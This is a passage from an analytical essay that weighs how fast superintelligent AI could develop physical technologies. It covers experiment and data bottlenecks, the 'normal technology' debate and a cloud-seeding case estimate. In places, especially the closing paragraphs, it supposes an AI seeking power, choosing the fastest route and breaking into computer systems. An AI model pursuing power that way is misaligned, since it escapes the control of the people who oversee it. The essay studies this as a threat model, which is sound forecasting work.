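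MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical experiments would reduce the speed-up, especially those that must be done in sequence. But they point out that overall progress is an average, so rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could make up for it even if medicine and particle physics made none. They also expect AIs to put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results, and people to invest heavily in equipment.

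The point about averages is sound, but it makes the estimate less useful for judging real-world power, because a century's worth of progress could be mostly theorems and software. As Luuk notes, a theorem gives nobody physical control until someone builds something with it.

In one version of their calculation, thinking and physical inputs such as equipment combine like this:

research input = thinking^0.7 × physical inputs^0.3

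Under this formula, if thinking increases 10,000-fold and equipment stays the same, research input still rises about 630-fold, so enough thought can always make up for a shortage of experiments. That may be roughly true of a whole economy, where researchers can turn to other problems, but thought can't replace a trial in which patients have to take a drug for a year.

A footnote describes a harsher version suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. AIs first do the research tasks that can run in parallel, then mostly wait for experiments that have to run in sequence. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds about 1.7 times today's rate of progress. Ten million times the effort makes progress about 13 times as fast, only slightly more than the tenfold increase MacAskill and Moorhouse need for their argument. This version also leaves out the fact that discoveries get harder to make, and they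 concede that "the case no longer seems clear".

They also allow for a lag of a few years before extra research effort produces new technology, similar to the initial delay Amodei expects. This lag would postpone the decade of rapid progress but not prevent it.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) are less willing to quantify the speed-up. They cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They calculate that AI developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. However, they apply this only to the thinking part of research. Artificial researchers would still have to run experiments, and how much extra computing power would help with those depends on the field.

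### Shortages of data and practice

An AI may also have to wait for data to learn from. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) that this would slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating. Today's AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn a job, but Davidson expects AIs working on AI research to invent much more efficient ways of learning. He expects a method developed on digital tasks to work for physical jobs too, because the same learning method can master both chess and Go, even though a program trained to play chess can't play Go. If a thousand people in one occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI would have about 300 years of experience to study.

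Davidson sees two main reasons why data would still slow AI progress. Once AIs surpass human experts, they can no longer improve by copying them and have to produce better examples themselves. They would also have no textbooks or tutorials on the techniques they had just invented. But he expects these handicaps to be about equally large at every stage, so progress that would have accelerated without them would still accelerate. He would be surprised if they made the explosion in AI software take more than twice as long.

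This reasoning works for delays that lengthen every step by the same proportion, but not for delays that add a fixed wait to each step. If the first of ten advances takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all ten take about two years. If a shortage of data makes each one take 50% longer, they take about three years, and each is still quicker than the last. But if each advance instead needs an additional six-month physical test that nobody can shorten, the ten take about seven years, and advances never come more often than once every six months. Davidson's subject is training data, so he doesn't claim to have dealt with this problem. An AI can't learn from recordings of people at work what happens when someone tries something new.

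Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, thinks that AI needs much more contact with the world than Davidson allows. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AIs improving themselves inside a data centre would not become superintelligent at most things:

1. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practice.
2. AI companies have plenty of writing about most tasks but few records of people actually doing them.
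3. Learning from fewer examples doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't replace practice. An AI that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether it is really improving, and some information, such as what customers will choose to buy, doesn't exist until people act.
5. To become good at most tasks, AI therefore has to work in the real economy, where learning takes time.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In one of the weather experiments, which closely fits Reed's warning, a method designed to deceive forecasting models made nearly all the predicted rain disappear. An AI that trusted this result would mistakenly think it had learned to prevent floods.

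The hurricane forecasts count against a strong version of the argument, because Google DeepMind's model learned from past weather and was already very good when forecasters began using it. Reed could reply that forecasting, like programming, is an exception because complete records of the task already existed. The disagreement then depends on how many important tasks have such records and how quickly AI companies could create the rest. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that Reed doubts recordings would be a quick solution. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, he would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and further delays, which together could add several years.

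If Reed is right, superintelligence will arrive later than Davidson expects, which gives people more time. But because it would arrive after years of work in factories, hospitals and laboratories, it would also have more of the measurements and equipment it would need to gain physical power. According to Transformer, the two sides mostly agree that even a fully general AI would have to wait for experiments that run in sequence. Learning which medicines slow ageing, for instance, might take 60 years.

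### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. For almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

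Narayanan and Kapoor also think the outside world limits how fast people can develop new uses of AI. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but the process took more than two decades because they could safely expand testing only a little in each round. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up these experiments quickly.

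They also describe a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Reusing old data can fail this way even when the records are accurate.

This is good evidence about how quickly companies and hospitals adopt a technology, but weaker evidence about an AI trying to gain power, which wouldn't need to retrain a workforce or satisfy a hospital's safety rules. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, so they don't estimate what a superintelligent AI could do.

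In a 2026 talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework is correct unless a future break with the past, such as AI that improves itself, makes AI's effects very different from those of earlier technologies. He doesn't think self-improvement would automatically lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. New treatments often need trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead. He believes people are already close to the limit on a surprising number of tasks.

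Both of his examples look less restrictive given these cases. Moderna's vaccine went from design to authorisation in less than a year, and AI forecasting has shown that earlier hurricane forecasts had not reached the limit that chaos sets.

### Estimating one technology at a time

Many of these arguments are about technology in general, but Epoch AI wants people to estimate how long AIs would take to develop a specific technology. The only public example Epoch could think of was Binder's design for solar power that doubles within weeks. Cloud seeding is a good candidate for a second example because trials have produced real numbers.

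We define the technology as cloud seeding that adds 5% to a whole winter's snow in a chosen mountain range, confirmed by a randomised trial. We assume a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts. They have permission to seed, and they have drones, radars and snow gauges for ten pairs of mountain ranges. Each pair has 20 suitable storms a winter, as in Wyoming.

The time needed depends on how much of the winter's snow comes from storms suitable for seeding. In the Wyoming simulations, seeding added 5% to the snow from storms with supercooled water but only 1.5% to the snow from all storms, which implies that the suitable storms brought about 30% of the total. To raise the winter's total by 5%, seeding would have to add about 17% to the snow from each suitable storm in a mountain range like that, but only 5% in a moister range where nearly every storm was suitable. The table scales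 up from the Wyoming team's plan, which needed about 150 storms to detect a 15% increase.

| | Dry range, 30% of snow from suitable storms | Moist range, nearly all snow from suitable storms |
|---|---|---|
| Increase needed in each suitable storm | 17% | 5% |
| Storms needed to confirm it | About 120 | About 1,350 |
| Winters with one pair of ranges | 6 | 68 |
| Winters with ten pairs | 1 | 7 |
| Winters with ten pairs and very good forecasts (correlation 0.9) | 1 | 2 |

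The dry range needs an effect more than three times as large as the one in the simulations, which would be easy to detect but hard to achieve. Its clouds may not contain enough supercooled water, and if they don't, no amount of research would make the technology work there. The moist range needs a more realistic effect, but confirming it would take longer.

Before the trial, the AIs would have to install the equipment, study different kinds of storm and improve the method. If installation took one year and the rest took three winters, which is only a guess, the whole project would take 5 to 11 years. Working in both hemispheres would give the AIs two winters a year and shorten the project to 3 to 6 years, provided that southern mountains responded like northern ones.

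Adding more AIs would hardly change this estimate, because thinking takes up very little of the time. Equipment matters much more. With one pair of ranges instead of ten, the trial in the moist range would take 68 winters instead of 7. Smarter AIs could help by forecasting storms better or inventing a stronger method of seeding. They could also skip the trial and start seeding at once, as many water managers do today, but then they would not know how much snow they were adding.

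Even with ample equipment and automatic permission, this technology would take several years. That is far less than the eighty years people have spent on cloud seeding, and the low end of the estimate would still count as a fast physical takeoff if other technologies moved at the same pace. Other technologies could be much quicker or slower, so Epoch examines them separately.

### How the choice of cases affects the comparison

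Cloud seeding is close to the worst case for rapid progress because its effect is weak, its outcomes are noisy and there are few chances to test it. Anyone who chooses a main example because it took eighty years will tend to conclude that experiments are slow. Nuclear weapons and the mRNA vaccine create the opposite bias, because people remember them for working quickly. Epoch AI's examples of successful foresight, such as Arthur C. Clarke's plan for communications satellites, which was about 19 years ahead of its time, have the same bias. The record of foresight might look much worse if Epoch could also count failed predictions.

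Three of the nine cases in the comparison concern the weather, where nobody can produce a storm on demand. None of the nine is purely digital, although an AI could gain a lot of power by breaking into computer systems, where tests may take seconds. Luuk accepts that his argument is weakest for purely digital cases.

The historical record can also make experiments look slower than they are, because it includes other delays, such as the wait for critics to find the errors in Climax II. But people mostly work on technologies they have some way to test, so history contains few attempts at anything as unfamiliar as molecular nanotechnology. Such a technology might need far more tests than any of these cases did.

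Past technologies, including the ones in these cases, may also be a poor guide to AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. An AI would still have to wait for cells to grow and storms to arrive, but it might need far fewer tests than people did.

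Which cases matter also depends on the question. A patient with scarred lungs needs a treatment for that disease, so quick progress elsewhere doesn't help, but an AI seeking power could choose whichever route was fastest. If it had ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance of being quick, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was quick. If one of those routes were cloud seeding, its eighty years of slow progress would be almost no evidence about the other nine.
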